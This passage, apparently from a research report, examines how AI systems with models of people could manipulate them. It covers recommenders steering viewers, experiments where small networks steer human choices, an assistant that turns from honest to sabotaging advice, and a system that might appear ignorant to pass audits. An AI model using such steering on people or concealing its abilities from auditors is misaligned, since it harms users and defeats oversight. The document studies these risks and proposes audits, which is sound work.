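Manipulation depends more on generalization. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a system with a good psychological model could predict what mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to its actions. A table of past responses can help only if somebody has already tried the trick. To deceive a security guard in a situation no guard has faced, a system has to generalize from other situations, and it probably needs some evidence about that guard.

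This can happen even if the designers don't intend it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a video recommender trained to keep people watching. It might steer viewers into long series, which they finish because they have already spent hours on them. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system has more opportunities for this when it optimizes over a long period, since nobody becomes addicted in a single step. This fits the world-model theorem, which applies to agents with goals that take many steps, but not to agents that optimize only the next outcome.

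Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, asked which knowledge about people is most dangerous. They simulated a recommender that chooses one of 1,000 videos a day for a viewer and tries to get the viewer to finish it. Five numbers describe what the viewer enjoys, and five describe which tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on them. The probability that they finish a video is

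P = exp(−E − T)

where E is the squared distance between the video and what the viewer enjoys, and T is the squared distance between the video's tricks and those that work on the viewer. The video is worth 10 − 100E to the viewer, with zero as the value of doing something else. If E is 0.2 and T is 0.05, the viewer finishes the video 78% of the time and is 10 points worse off. If E is 0.05 and T is 0.4, they finish it 64% of the time and are 5 points better off. The recommender picks the first video.

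A recommender given all ten numbers got viewers to finish about 77% of its videos but left them an average of 2.4 points worse off. One that always chose the video they would like best got them to finish 46% and left them about 3 points better off. A third recommender started with none of the ten numbers and under 40% success, but its choices became steadily more like those of the fully informed one. Withholding information about people may therefore achieve little if the system can learn from their reactions. But Gorman and Armstrong had given this third recommender the formula for how viewers' tastes and weaknesses combine, so it was not a response table and only had to learn the ten numbers for one person.

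### Whether oversight teaches a system about people

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, in a conversation transcribed in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). The main counterargument, in Shah's summary, is that people who oversee how a system reasons will probably teach it about themselves. Suppose an AI system designs vaccines. If researchers reward it only when a vaccine works in the laboratory, it can learn very little about people from the reward. If they also rate its reasoning, it can learn what they find convincing. To prevent this, they would have to stop rating the reasoning, and they might then miss a system that gets good results for dangerous reasons.

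Shah prefers to rate how much a system models people on a scale from 0 to 10, rather than sort systems into those that do and those that don't. Shah thinks a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task. Shah guessed that rating a physics system's reasoning might multiply the information it receives about people by ten, a figure Shah admitted to making up, but would add only about 1% for a marketing system, which has to learn about people anyway. The clinic's predictor is at the marketing end of the scale, so leaving out oversight would do almost nothing to keep it from learning about people.

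Garrabrant replies that after 20 years of serious effort, researchers might be able to look inside a system and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people, but sees no hope that they could tell whether a system thinking about people is trying to manipulate them or help them. On this view, a system with no human model is safer because any thought about people would be a warning sign. Shah is more optimistic about oversight but agrees that it is harder when the work a system is meant to do resembles manipulation.

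Garrabrant and Shah disagree less in practice than they seem to. Garrabrant wants more research on avoiding human models because few people work on it. Shah doubts that a plan with very little human modelling could succeed and wants more work on oversight, but would still rather see AI progress in physics and engineering than in sales and marketing. Kumar and Garrabrant had already acknowledged that systems with so little human modelling would be hard to build and use. Even a transport system is for people, so a description of the design task will contain some information about them.

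### Steering people with a very small network

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports the clearest experiment on how much a system needs to know about people to steer them. The researchers first trained a network to predict people's choices in a simple task. They then trained a second system to steer that network towards a chosen goal, which took far more practice than real participants could have provided. Finally, they tested the second system on new people.

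In the first task, people chose repeatedly between two squares, and some choices earned a cent. The steering system set when each square would pay, but had to give both the same number of rewards. In the second, people pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one, and the system controlled only the order of the symbols. In the third, people invested money with a partner, played by the system, that returned some amount to them. The system's goal was either to earn as much as possible or to make both players' earnings equal.

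| Task | People who supplied training data | New people | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target square 70% of the time | 50% if they had no preference |
| Rare symbol | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors with a random order |
| Investment, selfish partner | 232 | 209 | Partner earned more | A partner who returned random amounts |
| Investment, fair partner | 232 (the same people) | 155 | Earnings were more equal | A partner who returned random amounts |

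All four differences were statistically clear. In the symbol task, the steering system had no information about any individual's responses, so it succeeded without telling people apart.

The networks that predicted people had only three to ten units in the layer that kept track of past choices. Each worked for one task and could not have taken a text message as input. Their transfer was also modest, since the new people came from the same online labour market and the tasks stayed the same. But after training on ordinary sequences, the networks did have to predict reactions to sequences designed to mislead. In the first task, the steering system got the network to choose the target 76.4% of the time, somewhat more often than real people did.

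Knowledge specific to people still mattered. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a steering system against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards. This system achieved only 58.1% against the network trained on people. The test was another simulation, so it doesn't show exactly how the system would have done with real participants.

Comparing the result with 50% does not show that a trained network was necessary, though. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning entry in a later competition to influence people's choices in almost the same two-choice task. The entry was a hand-written rule that relied on people's liking for regular patterns. The 262 participants who faced this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time, about as often as in the 2020 experiment.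 The rule responded to people's choices but contained no model fitted to human data. The insight about patterns came from its designers, as the assumption about message B came from the clinic's staff.

The organizers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), reports that entries based on mathematical models of choice did best. This probably refers to schedules fixed in advance, since the winning rule adapted to each participant. Even among fixed schedules, the advantage was small. According to the winning team's account, *Behind RaCaS*, the team designed its best fixed schedule by intuition alone, and it reached about 64%, not significantly worse than the top fixed schedule.

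A trained model had a clearer advantage in *Learning to Lie* (2025), where an AI assistant advised teams of people honestly for 10 rounds and then tried to harm their decisions for 15. An assistant that used a model trained on data did more damage than one that used a hand-built psychological model (p < 0.05). But the experiment had only 25 teams.

### Is a bandit algorithm enough for serious harm?

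The participants in these experiments lost a few cents at most. Whether equally simple systems could do serious harm is disputed. One argument is that a bandit algorithm could, if a single message worked on everyone. If a text made anyone who read it give all their savings to a company, an algorithm with that text among its options would find it after a few sends, without any model of why it worked. If no such text exists yet, a platform that rewards whatever gets the most response gives thousands of writers a reason to look for one.

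The opposing argument is that finding the text is the hard part, and that deceiving each person may take a different text. Suppose there are 1,000 texts, and each would deceive a different 0.1% of patients. The clinic's table would show 0.1% in every row, so no text would look better than the others. A system that could use each patient's records to pick the right text would deceive them all.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different cases. A table is enough when many people share a weakness and somebody has already written the message that exploits it. Transfer matters when nobody has written the message, and person-specific prediction matters when people's weaknesses differ. The weak results of most digital twins suggest that matching messages to individuals is still difficult. Choosing among untried messages for a whole population is much easier. Ashokkumar and colleagues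 showed that GPT-4 can help with this, and they noted the risk of misuse.

Writers who copy each week's most successful posts also do much of what a response predictor would do. The platform's software may contain only counts, while the human models are in the writers' heads, so a rule banning human models from software would not affect this arrangement.

### The three tests as an audit

An auditor could apply the three tests to a system whose developers say it has no human model. Transfer needs two rows in the table because predicting new people requires a different comparison from predicting new situations.

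| Test | What to hold out | What to compare with | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people | Patients from a population that is not in the training data | Average response rates, and forecasts from another patient's record | A patient's own record improves forecasts about a different kind of request |
| New situations | A whole domain, such as blood donation, with results from after the end of training | The average of past effects, a rule based on length, and the same system without the message's wording | Lower error than all three, including where length gives no clue |
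| New combinations | Two-thirds of the 36 messages | The additive model | Correct predictions where one part changes the effect of another, and many sensible changes after one change of belief |
| Counterfactuals | Later months in which the clinic picks each patient's message at random | A forecast that gives everyone the same effect | More accurate predictions of who benefits from which message |

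The auditor should fix the comparisons and required margins before seeing any results, and should give each row a separate verdict. A system that passes only the second row can help somebody choose a message for a whole town, but that result does not show that it can pick out a vulnerable person. The last row uses repeated messages because nobody can check a true counterfactual.

If a system passes, people should stop treating their approval of its work as independent evidence that the work is good. For the transport system, they could instead simulate a day's traffic and measure journey times. A pass would not show that the system manipulates anyone. Carroll and colleagues note that a system can have an incentive to influence people but not act on it, for example because it had too little training.

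Failing the test would justify a much weaker conclusion, because the system may contain information about people that it did not use in the test, or it may have learned to appear ignorant. One way to check is to briefly train both it and a similar system that has never had human data on the same few hundred human responses. If the first system learns much faster, it probably already contained information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that training in computer-generated virtual worlds is much less likely to produce human models than training on human text and video, so a system trained in such worlds would make a good comparison.

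Garrabrant would also want to know whether probes can find information about people inside the system. If the system does not use that information, it is not a human model under the definition used here, but it still matters to someone who wants any thought about people to be a warning sign.

Failing these tests would not show that a system is safe to use on people either. The networks in the steering experiments would have failed most of them. A system that chooses what people see therefore also needs a direct test for harm, whether it passes or fails. The clinic could send a random 5% of its patients a message chosen at random from an approved list, then compare them with the other patients on outcomes the software does not optimize, such as complaints and missed appointments.

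*Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes checking behaviour logs for manipulation by fitting a four-unit network to each user's choices and flagging users whose reactions to rewards drift outside the normal range. In the paper's data from the two-squares and rare-symbol tasks, 36% of people resisted steering, and their earlier behaviour helped predict who would. Real logs would be harder to interpret because people's habits also change for ordinary reasons.

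Successful steering can look like a preference if we see only people's choices. In the competition, people under the winning rule chose the target square about twice as often as the other, as they might have if it had paid better. But they collected no more rewards than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents on average, compared with 24.6 cents for the others.
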